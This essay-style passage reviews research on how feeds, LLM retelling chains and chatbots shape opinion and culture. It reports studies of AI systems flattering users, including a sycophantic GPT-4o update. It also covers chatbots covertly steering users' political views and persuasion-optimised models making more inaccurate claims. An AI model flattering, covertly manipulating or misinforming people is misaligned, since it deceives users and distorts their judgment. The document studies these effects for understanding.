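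The effects can reach people who never open the app. Belén Laspra, commenting on the X experiment for Science Media Centre Spain, notes that although only about 21% of American adults say they use X, journalists and politicians are unusually active there and bring its topics into newspapers and parliaments. Malhotra suggests that social media may polarize politicians, campaign workers and interest groups more than ordinary voters. A random sample of users contains very few such people, so a strong effect on them would hardly change the sample's average.

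Norms are especially hard to study by changing some people's feeds. Suppose that ranked feeds have slowly made it acceptable across a whole country to insult strangers over politics. People in both arms of an experiment will have learned this norm from colleagues, relatives and television as well as from their phones. Giving one group a different feed for seven weeks would not persuade its members that others disapprove of insults, since others no longer do. A survey would find the two groups equally tolerant, however much of the change ranking had caused.

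In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) used a simulation to look for effects on a debate as a whole. Their model first determines which politicians and news outlets each user sees, and then which of those accounts' posts the user retweets. They fitted it month by month to Italian political Twitter from 2018 to 2022, then replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. Previously separate audiences began to overlap. Modularity, a measure of how sharply a network divides into clusters, fell by 0.11 on average when everyone had the chronological feed. When only a tenth of users had it, modularity still fell in 86% of simulations.

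The model shows how a feed could reorganise a debate without changing any individual's survey answers, but it is not evidence that a feed has done so. It contains no opinions, and people who read the same newspaper can still disagree about what it says. It also assumes that users never retweet a politician or outlet they had not retweeted the month before. This excludes the discovery of new accounts, which is how ranking seems to have changed opinions on X.

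A better experiment would assign feeds to whole schools, towns or networks of friends, so that people and those they learn from change together. It would capture more of the nine points in the example above, but still not a change that had already spread across a country. To measure that, researchers have to compare countries, which also differ in many other ways. Cunningham cites figures for a dozen countries between 1978 and 2020, in which affective polarization rose in some, including the United States, and fell in others. Social media spread in all of them, so if ranked feeds do increase hostility between parties, other forces outweighed that effect in some countries.

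## What happens to ideas when language models retell them

A language model that summarises, translates or rewrites a post changes its wording, whereas ranking algorithms leave it unchanged. In the Price equation, this change affects the transformation term, Δz. To find the direction of the effect, researchers run transmission chains in which a model replaces each human reteller.

### A model as a link in a chain

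Suppose one program summarises a news report for a newsletter, another shortens the newsletter for an app, and a third turns the app's version into a spoken bulletin. Each works only from the text it receives and its operator's instruction. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, write this as

sₜ₊₁ ~ T(sₜ | C)

Here sₜ is the text after t retellings, C is the instruction, and T is the model, which assigns a probability to every possible next text. The sign ~ means the next text is drawn at random from those probabilities. Nothing else carries over from earlier versions, so if the newsletter leaves out a name, the app can restore it only by guessing.

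When a language model rephrases a sentence, then rephrases the result, and so on, each version depends only on the one before it. Mathematicians call such a process a Markov chain. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had four fairly small models rephrase single sentences 50 times. When a model always produced the most likely next word, it soon began repeating earlier sentences. One model kept switching between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". When words were picked partly at random, the models took longer to repeat a sentence. Different models ended up with different wordings. Sentences still recurred when two models took turns.

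Models rarely repeated longer texts word for word. For these texts, an attractor is usually a typical length, tone or degree of confidence rather than a particular sentence.

### The pull of prior assumptions

An older theorem explains why a chain can end up reflecting its retellers more than the original story. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed chains in which each learner hears examples from the previous learner, infers the language behind them, and produces examples for the next. The learners use Bayes' rule to combine these examples with a prior, which is how probable they thought each language was beforehand. If they then choose each language with a probability equal to their updated belief in it, the chain converges on the prior, whatever the first learner heard.

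Suppose everyone in a village assumes that 80% of quarrels are calm. Each villager hears one detail of a quarrel, which fits the teller's version 90% of the time, and then settles on a harsh or a calm version. By Bayes' rule, a harsh version turns calm in about 37.4% of retellings and a calm one turns harsh in about 9.4%. In the long run, the share of calm versions depends only on these two rates:

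calm share = 0.374 / (0.374 + 0.094) ≈ 0.80

If the quarrel was harsh, the chance that a villager tells a calm version is 37% after one retelling, 57% after two and 77% after five. With details that are 99% reliable, it takes ten retellings to reach 37%, but the chance still approaches 80% as the retellings continue. The villagers' assumption affects every retelling, while the real quarrel affects the chain only at the start.

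Kalish (2007), in *Iterated Learning*, confirmed the prediction by having people learn how one quantity depends on another. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), the participants converged on a rising straight line within one to four generations, whatever relationship the first person had seen.

Researchers have since used such chains to infer what language models assume, as in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024). But the theorem requires learners who choose each version with the probability they assign to it. If the villagers instead always pick the version they think is more likely, the chain ends at 50% calm when details are 90% reliable and at 100% calm when they are 75% reliable. So a modest assumption can become universal. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* stresses this possibility for human languages.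 *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) describes a way to test which of these two ways a given model chooses.

The theorem also assumes that learners have no evidence except what the previous learner produced. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with video games that were new to the players. Eight people in each chain took turns playing, with only two lives each, and wrote advice for the next player. The chains improved almost as fast as individuals with unlimited lives, presumably because each player could test the advice against the game. A model that summarises a summary without opening the original cannot check what it has been given in this way.

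### An early ChatGPT and its taste for bad news

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, tested the January 2023 version of ChatGPT on material from five earlier studies of people. They told it to summarise each story and make it shorter, then had it repeat the task twice, each time on its own latest summary. Each experiment had five such chains.

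When ChatGPT summarised a story about a woman flying to Australia, it kept a larger share of the negative details, such as sitting near a man with "a nasty cold", than of the positive ones, such as an upgrade to business class. The gap was about 12 percentage points. It was about 6 points for details that fitted gender stereotypes over those that did not, 32 points for social over non-social information, and 52 points for warnings of danger in a product report, such as a shoe strap that can cause sprained ankles. ChatGPT also tended to resolve ambiguous details negatively. For example, a man who "takes" an old woman's bag could be helping her or robbing her, and the summaries mostly made such characters look bad.

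Human participants had shown the same preferences in the original studies, but Acerbi and Stubbersfield noted two differences. ChatGPT kept gossip better than everyday social information, while the original study had reported no such gap among people. ChatGPT also favoured details that fit gender stereotypes from the first summary, whereas people at first kept more of the details that broke them and favoured the stereotypical ones only later in the chain. The researchers suggest that human biases can arise separately in attention, memory and communication, while a model's can come only from its training text.

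Most of the change happened in the first summary, so these biases did not require a long chain. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it covers one model that is nearly four years old. It also used a single prompt and, for most of the biases, a single story.

### Where longer chains settle

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) compared models and tasks in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They gave 20 human-written texts to six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3. The models had to rephrase a text, take inspiration from it or continue it. Each combination of text, model and task ran five times for 50 steps, making 1,800 chains. Software scored the texts for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

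For each model, task and property, the researchers fitted a straight line:

final score = I + s × initial score

The attractor's position is I / (1 − s), and its strength is 1 − s. If I is 0.12 and s is 0.4 for positivity, which runs from −1 to 1, the attractor lies at 0.2 and has a strength of 0.6. A cheerful text that starts at 0.7 would score 0.40 after 50 steps and 0.28 after another 50, moving closer to 0.2 each time. If the strength were zero, texts would keep their original differences.

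Perez and colleagues counted any slope between −1 and 1 as an attractor, so finding one for every combination shows little by itself. The differences in strength are more informative. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to nearly zero. The pull was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. When the researchers varied only how much freedom the instruction allowed, more freedom again produced a stronger pull.

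The direction of change sometimes depended on the model. GPT-3.5 shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o-mini lengthened them. Results after one step also did not always predict later results. In one comparison, Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after the first step, but Llama's were much less toxic after nine. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) cites related work on repeated translation, paraphrasing and the rewriting of computer code.

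Chains can also replace facts instead of deleting them. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate texts out of English and back 100 times. In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car. After ten rounds through Thai, the story was that a bus had been fined. After 100, it was that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation because a large rock had hit it. On news articles, the same model lost facts about a quarter as fast when translating through French. Stricter instructions and less random word choice also reduced the damage.

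### One news story, a hundred retellings

Ghafouri and Ferrara used a more recent model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and an invented news story of 195 words. In it, a city council votes 6–3 to spend $4.7 million on renovating three libraries. A councilman who voted against the plan warns that the budget is likely to grow and points to a parks project that cost 40% more than planned. The researchers told the model at every step to "share the important parts" with the next AI agent. They ran 100 chains of 100 steps and tracked 26 elements of the story, such as names, dates, figures, quotations and hedges.

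On average, 8.8 of the 26 elements survived. The chains lost most of the others within 20 retellings. By then the model had produced a short version that it could repeat, and the text changed little afterwards. The final texts had about 50 words. The city's name survived in every chain and the vote count in 30% of them. Half of the hedges and speakers' claims were gone after one retelling, and half of the quotations and percentages after one to three.

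Ghafouri and Ferrara worry that tentative claims will reach readers as plain assertions. The library story is only weak evidence for this, because it contained just two hedges and the speakers' claims disappeared just as quickly. A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from extremely cautious to absurdly certain, and ran 100 chains from each. The texts started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness. After 100 steps they were all close to 4.4, with only 0.6 points between the highest and lowest.

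The model made the cautious texts bolder and the boastful ones more modest. Readers of the final versions could no longer tell from the wording whether the original author had been guessing or claiming certainty.

Retelling also removed much of the disagreement. One text set out three views on how organisations should use personal data, and its retellings kept fewer than one of them on average, judging by keywords. The share of texts that mentioned trade-offs fell from 100% to 59%. Later versions often replaced the original's description of what different people believed with a framework of headings or numbered points. In separate chains about housing and a controversial campus speaker, arguments that people find persuasive kept 25% of their key phrases, while weaker arguments kept 14%. The model preserved arguments for and against each proposal about equally well, so it showed little political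 bias on these two issues.

Emotion also faded. A language model rated emotional intensity on a seven-point scale, and a very excited post about a new job fell from 6.8 to 3.7. Another set of chains started from posts that the researchers wrote to express one emotion each. Joy, anger and anxiety usually remained the main emotion after 100 steps. Disgust, which in this post expressed moral condemnation, remained the main emotion in only 4% of chains and mostly turned into hope or anxiety.

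This could affect norms, because people learn what others will not tolerate partly from how strongly those others condemn it. If a model summarised an office's complaints about late messages in the same way, managers might underestimate how much the staff minded. On social media, where readers tend to overestimate each other's outrage, a calmer retelling could instead make their impression more accurate.

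### What human readers made of the results

For each kind of text, Ghafouri and Ferrara recruited about 200 people, who read either originals or versions that had gone through 100 steps and a final rewriting for a human reader. Readers of the original library story answered an average of 81% of four factual questions correctly, while readers of the retold version averaged 42%. Only 1% of the second group could identify the councilman who had voted against the plan. The gap is mostly due to details missing from the retold text, such as the councilman's name, rather than to readers forgetting them. Readers partly noticed the loss and rated the retold story as less informative, but the two groups supported the renovation about equally.

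The sweetener texts had the opposite effect on trust. On a seven-point scale, readers rated the credibility of a cautious text 3.8 in the original and 4.4 in the retold version. For an overconfident text, the ratings were 3.4 and 4.3. Readers also said they were more willing to share the retold versions, by 1.0 point for the cautious text and 0.5 for the overconfident one. In the Price equation, the change in wording (Δz) might then also raise the number of copies (w).

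However, the researchers had deliberately made some of the originals too timid or too boastful, and any competent editor could have made them more credible, so the experiment does not show that readers prefer a machine's retelling to a well-written original. Readers also found the retold emotional posts less genuine, and they rated the retold text about the campus speaker as less fair to both sides than the original (4.5, down from 6.5).

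### Do models favour bad news or tone it down?

ChatGPT kept bad news in its retellings in 2023, while Gemini toned down strong feelings in 2026. The models, their training, the prompts, the source texts and what the researchers measured all differed.

The studies may appear to conflict largely because they measured different things. Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which events survived, while Ghafouri and Ferrara rated how much emotion the text expressed. A summary can keep the bad news by mentioning the sick passenger, but in a tone too flat to convey disgust. Gemini's chains fit this explanation, since angry posts nearly always remained angry but became less negative in tone.

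Ghafouri and Ferrara tested the effect of the prompt more directly. After the 100th step, they changed the instruction and told Gemini to share the text with a human reader. The table shows how often each post's original emotion was still the main one.

| Original emotion | After 100 steps | After rewriting for a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
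| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

One new instruction removed more anxiety and anger than 100 steps under the old one. Most of the posts that changed became hopeful. The researchers suspect that the model's training to be helpful leads it to cheer people up, but they did not test this. The new instruction mentioned a human reader, but it also dropped the request for only the important parts, so the mention of a reader may not be the whole cause.

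Perez and colleagues provide the best evidence on the other explanations. Chains of Llama 3 8B settled on less positive text than those of most other models, and the freer tasks led to more positive text than rephrasing did. They also compared two models before and after fine-tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Fine-tuning strengthened the pull towards low toxicity but barely changed the level of positivity the chains settled on.

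The prompt and the choice of model can therefore both change the tone of a retelling. The evidence that fine-tuning does so is weaker. None of these studies gave the 2023 stories to a newer model with the original prompt, so we can't say how much each factor contributed to the difference between ChatGPT and Gemini.

### How closely real retellings resemble these chains

Ghafouri and Ferrara used one model at one setting. They expect other models to show the same general pattern, but Perez and colleagues found differences between models, so others may settle at different levels of confidence or emotion.

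The result also depends on their instruction. A model told to pass on the important parts can drop the rest, and it is told this 100 times, so the figure of 8.8 facts partly reflects the prompt. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulations in which language models stand in for people, makes a similar criticism of the field. The researchers judged that about half of the prompts constrained the models in ways that predetermined the outcome. When they reran five of the experiments under stricter rules, many of the reported effects, including the decay of messages in a telephone game, disappeared or reversed. They also object that a model with no memory, told only to paraphrase, does not absorb a story and connect it with other beliefs, as a person would when retelling it. This is a serious problem for using such chains to study human gossip, but less so for studying what software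 does to a news report, since much of that software has no memory either.

Few real texts pass through 100 models in a row. The length of the chains matters most for slow changes, such as the replacement of viewpoints by frameworks. It matters much less for hedges and quotations, half of which disappeared within one to three steps, or for the biases of early ChatGPT, which appeared in its first summary. One or two retellings could remove a dissenter's argument from a news story.

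The chain experiments leave out the people who edit machine summaries, add what they know and sometimes go back to the source. A newsletter editor who checks the council's minutes can restore the councilman's warning, no matter how many programs have dropped it.

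## Text generated to persuade or to please

A language model can write a dozen versions of a reply in seconds, and its operator can have a second program, called a reward model, select one before anyone reads them. Engineers usually train the reward model on records of how people reacted to earlier replies. It scores each new draft by predicting, for example, how far the draft would change a reader's mind. The operator can send the highest-scoring draft, or use the scores to adjust the language model so that it writes more replies like the high-scoring ones.

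### The best of twelve drafts

If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of n random drafts is expected to beat the average draft by this many standard deviations:

E(best of n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of drafts that score below x. The result is 0.56 SD for two drafts, 1.03 for four, 1.63 for twelve and 2.51 for a hundred. A draft 1.63 SD above average beats about 95% of the others. Most of the gain comes from the first few drafts, so the method doesn't need many drafts.

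A reward model only estimates what its operator wants. The top-scoring draft of twelve scores, on average, 1.63 SD above the mean. If scores have a correlation of 0.5 with real persuasiveness, that draft will be about 0.8 SD more persuasive than average. The same calculation applies to traits nobody meant to select. If scores have a correlation of −0.2 with accuracy, the chosen drafts will be about 0.3 SD less accurate than average.

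In the Price equation, the draft that reaches the reader has a fitness, w, of 1 and the other eleven have a fitness of 0, so selection accounts for all of the change. Someone who sees only the final text would mistake the change for transformation.

Choosing among a model's drafts can only produce replies the model could already write. Training can go further because it shifts the average draft, and the next round of drafts starts from that new average.

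### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants in the UK. Two of the experiments used best-of-many selection. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models for an average of about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The model argued for an assigned side of one of 707 issues. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

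| Change to the chatbot | Added effect (points) | Effect without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks the best of at least 12 drafts (two open models) | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.4 | 8.5 |
| Training on successful conversations (two open models) | 0.3, within the range of chance | 7.3 |

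Training models to persuade increased their persuasive effect by as much as 51%, and prompting increased it by as much as 27%. When a reward model selected its replies, a small open model became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a campaign would not need a leading company's best system. The same method added only about 0.6 points to commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models' drafts are more alike, which gives the reward model fewer distinct replies to select from.

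Chatbot versions that made more checkable factual claims tended to be more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions. Chatbots that appealed to a person's moral values were less persuasive than those simply told to be persuasive. Moral and emotional wording did little to change minds in these conversations, though it may help a post spread among people who already agree with it.

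Using personal information increased persuasion by less than one point in every test. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They also found no clear benefit from interaction, but the much larger British study did, with GPT-4.5 moving opinions by about 10.5 points in conversation and 6.9 points with a 200-word message.

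### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues checked the models' claims with fact-checking software, which they tested against professional fact-checkers. The software rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the share fell in the conditions that persuaded best. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

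The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Such a chatbot makes 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average chatbot in the study made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A listener therefore hears about seven false claims instead of one, and about 16 accurate ones instead of five. Listeners have no easy way to tell which claims are false before repeating them to friends.

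These results do not show that false claims persuade better than true ones, a point the UK's AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, stresses in *How do AI models persuade?*. David Rand, a senior author on the study, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a chatbot pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of good ones. Two results support this explanation. The number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, and one model became no more persuasive when they told it to invent information. The second result is weak evidence, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

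Persuasion and accuracy do not always conflict. Among models with the same later training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training on successful conversations made models more accurate without making them less persuasive. Persuasion and accuracy conflict when an operator rewards persuasion without penalising errors.

### Voters

In a companion study in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots campaign for presidential candidates. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. One supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points. Americans may have had firmer opinions about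 their candidates. Chatbots also produced double-digit shifts in a local vote on legalising psychedelic drugs, an issue on which fewer people are likely to have had settled views.

Facts mattered here too, since the chatbots became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using any. Most of their claims were accurate, but the chatbots campaigning for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate ones in all three countries.

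*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect found in the United States remained a month later. In the British experiments, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. A single conversation can therefore have a lasting effect on opinions, though most of the change fades. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on behaviour, such as whether people sign a petition, as well as on opinions.

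### Persuasion in everyday use

Researchers paid the people in these experiments to discuss a political topic, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to do so at such length. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary conditions. The researchers gave 3,160 registered voters in three American states a chatbot and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week with it on any subject. After four weeks, some of the chatbots began to argue against their users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants kept an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

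Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (interval 0.00 to 0.07). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would shift the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

The covert chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. These limited opportunities do not fully explain the small effect. Among people the covert arguments reached, the estimated shift was still only about 0.07 SD, and those whose habits gave the chatbot more openings shifted no more than the rest. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open one,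 which left little room for the dense factual argument that works best.

Covert persuasion also had drawbacks for the operator, as users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. However, they used it about as much during the study and trusted it no less.

For comparison, switching on X's ranked feed shifted political opinions by 0.12 SD in about seven weeks. The intervals overlap and the topics differ, but a feed ranked for engagement may have changed opinions more than a chatbot instructed to change them. Feeds show people political posts all day, but most people rarely mention politics to a chatbot. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with its model Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections.

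Sceptics add that opposing messages compete. If both parties in an election use equally good chatbots, a voter may hear from each, and the effects on her vote may largely cancel out. But she would still be left with the false claims from both sides, about 14 in total if the chatbots were of the most persuasive kind. Competition can also do little within a single conversation, where one company decides how the chatbot argues.

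The same methods can also correct mistakes. In nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. This worked even when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, as Waldron notes, so they were probably persuaded by the arguments rather than by any special faith in machines. People do consider the source, however. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT argue against common misconceptions about economics and found it less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. Mercier's view of people as vigilant would predict this, though here their vigilance protected false beliefs.

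### Training on approval

Companies train their main chatbots to give answers that users like, but rarely to change users' political opinions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this training. A model writes several replies to a prompt, and software rates them on a combination of signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and likely to please. Training then makes highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

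As with X's feed, the result depends on the weight of each signal. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. A quality signal scores a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a user-rating signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings have a fifth of the weight, the frank reply scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If they have two fifths, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

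In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, using a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery. The new version praised users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

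Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But a trial group of users liked it, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so the company went ahead. Measuring whether users are pleased is a poor way to detect sycophancy, because sycophantic answers can please them.

Flattery extended beyond that update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

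The team then had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering one rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In related experiments with imagined quarrels, it made no clear difference whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, or whether people thought a human had written it. Flattery had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. Participants also rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality, according to a 2025 preprint of the study.

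It is less clear how much of this effect came from flattery. In the experiments with imagined quarrels, the alternative reply agreed with the forum that the person was in the wrong, so part of the gap could come from criticism making people humbler. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, instead compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one that presented several points of view. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the flattering chatbot blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral one did, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. This suggests that the choice of comparison matters, although blame and perspective-taking are different outcomes from feeling in the right or wanting to apologise.

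Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants who used the flattering chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as they were to ask friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with other people. The researchers attribute this to how easily the chatbot made people feel understood, which made friends and relatives seem worse by comparison.

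### Engagement, persuasion and approval

| Target | What raises the score | Ideas it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Replies, clicks and viewing time | Provocative ones, including some that readers dislike |
| Persuasion | A change of opinion towards a chosen side | Whatever the operator wants people to believe, with many factual-sounding claims |
| Approval | Good ratings from the user | What the user already thinks, especially about herself |

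These targets can conflict. A post that makes a reader angry enough to reply does well on engagement but badly on approval. An argument that she is wrong about taxes may persuade her and still annoy her. Velez and colleagues used a reward model, trained to predict which replies people prefer, to score their covert replies and openly persuasive answers to the same messages. The covert replies scored 0.41 SD higher. Training for approval therefore probably selects against open persuasion, which gives users some protection against a chatbot that lectures them. Approval and engagement are easier to combine, because people say they are more likely to return to a chatbot that flatters them.

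Text generated to persuade also affects a culture differently from text generated to please. Successful persuasion moves many people towards the same view, and a survey could detect the shift. Flattery confirms what each person already believes, so its effects on different users may cancel out and leave the average opinion unchanged. On questions of conduct, however, flattery pushes everyone in a similar direction. If both sides in a quarrel are told they were right, neither has much reason to apologise, and the norm of admitting fault could weaken without any chatbot arguing against it.

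The sceptics' best arguments about political persuasion apply less well to flattery. Attention is not scarce when people bring their own problems to a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked AI for relationship advice. Competition may not limit flattery either, since rival companies all want good ratings. But not everyone prefers flattery. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

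## How much machine text people meet and take up

The experiments on persuasion and flattery measured how machine text affected the people who were shown it. How much those effects matter to a whole society depends on how much text machines write (production), how much of it people read or hear (exposure), and how much of it they go on to repeat, believe or act on (adoption). These amounts are easy to confuse, but they can differ widely. One recipe in a popular chatbot's answers could change what a whole town cooks, even if another program had published a million soup recipes that nobody opened.

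### Machine text on the web

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, estimated that AI had written or helped to write about 35% of new websites by the first half of 2025, up from almost none before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They drew 33 monthly samples of newly archived English pages, from August 2022 to May 2025, and ran each page's longest paragraph through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing.

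*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI in only 10% of 10,000 pages collected in July 2026. The figure is lower mainly because the sample included old pages. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was again 35%, though only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date and those pages may not be typical. The detector flagged about 9% of pages on commercial (.com) sites, 5% of .org pages and 1% of pages from American universities and government bodies.

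A detector is a model trained to distinguish machine text from human text by patterns of word choice and sentence structure. The one in this study scores each page from 0 (human) to 1 (machine), and the researchers counted pages scoring 0.2 or more as machine text. It flagged about 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022, when almost nobody had a chatbot, so nearly all of those flags must be mistakes. If it still wrongly flags 1% of human pages and misses no machine text, the true share of pages with machine text in July 2026 is about 9%, rather than the 10% it flagged. On university and government sites, where it flags few pages, roughly half of its flags may be mistakes.

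Missed machine text is harder to count, because nobody knows who wrote most pages. The Pew Research Center, which published the study, compared the detector with Pangram's main commercial model on 62,370 pages. The two agreed on 96%, but they would have agreed on about 90% by chance because both label most pages human. The detectors are therefore better at estimating totals than at judging a single page. Pangram also made the detector that Dolezal and colleagues used, so the two estimates of 35% are less independent than they look. Both estimates include pages that a person wrote and a model only edited, so they don't measure the share of ideas that came from machines.

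Dolezal and colleagues also found that two pages with AI text were on average 33% more similar in meaning than two pages without it, though both averages were below 0.1 on a scale where 1 means identical. Pages with AI text scored about twice as high for positive sentiment (0.70 against 0.34). Some of this gap may exist because AI text is most common on commercial sites, and sales copy tends to be cheerful whoever writes it. Months with more AI text also had more similar and more positive pages overall, but anything else that changed steadily over those years would show the same correlation.

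The researchers found no significant fall in accuracy or in variety of style, although 83% of the Americans they surveyed thought distinct writing styles were disappearing. Both null results are weak evidence that nothing changed. Fifty people checked claims from five articles each, at most 250 articles or about eight a month, so the study could easily have missed a modest rise in errors. Style was slightly more uniform in months with more AI text (a correlation of 0.24), but with so few months a correlation must exceed about a third to be significant.

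### What people see and hear

Music is a useful comparison because streaming services count both uploads and plays. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* reports that the company receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1 to 3% of streams, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). In 2025, up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, for example because software played the tracks to collect royalties. At that rate, if AI tracks had 2% of streams, they would make up about 0.3% of genuine listening.

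Streaming figures don't show that listeners have heard AI music and rejected it, because uploads include only new tracks, while people also stream decades of older music. Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and had excluded more than 42 million by October 2026. In the Price equation's terms, the company has deliberately lowered their fitness, w. By contrast, The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026) notes that Spotify's listeners have streamed AI-generated bands millions of times without being told how the music was made.

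People are also poor judges of their own exposure. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of streaming users think they have no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while Deezer's data show that 57% of people have some. If both figures describe the same people, at least 31% of all users wrongly think they have none.

Exposure to machine text is harder to measure. A count of web pages can overstate it, because most people never open most new pages, or understate it, because people also read a lot of machine text that the count leaves out. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults for a month and found that about six in ten visited a search page with an AI-generated summary. By 2026, around half of American adults said they used chatbots, and 24% used them daily.

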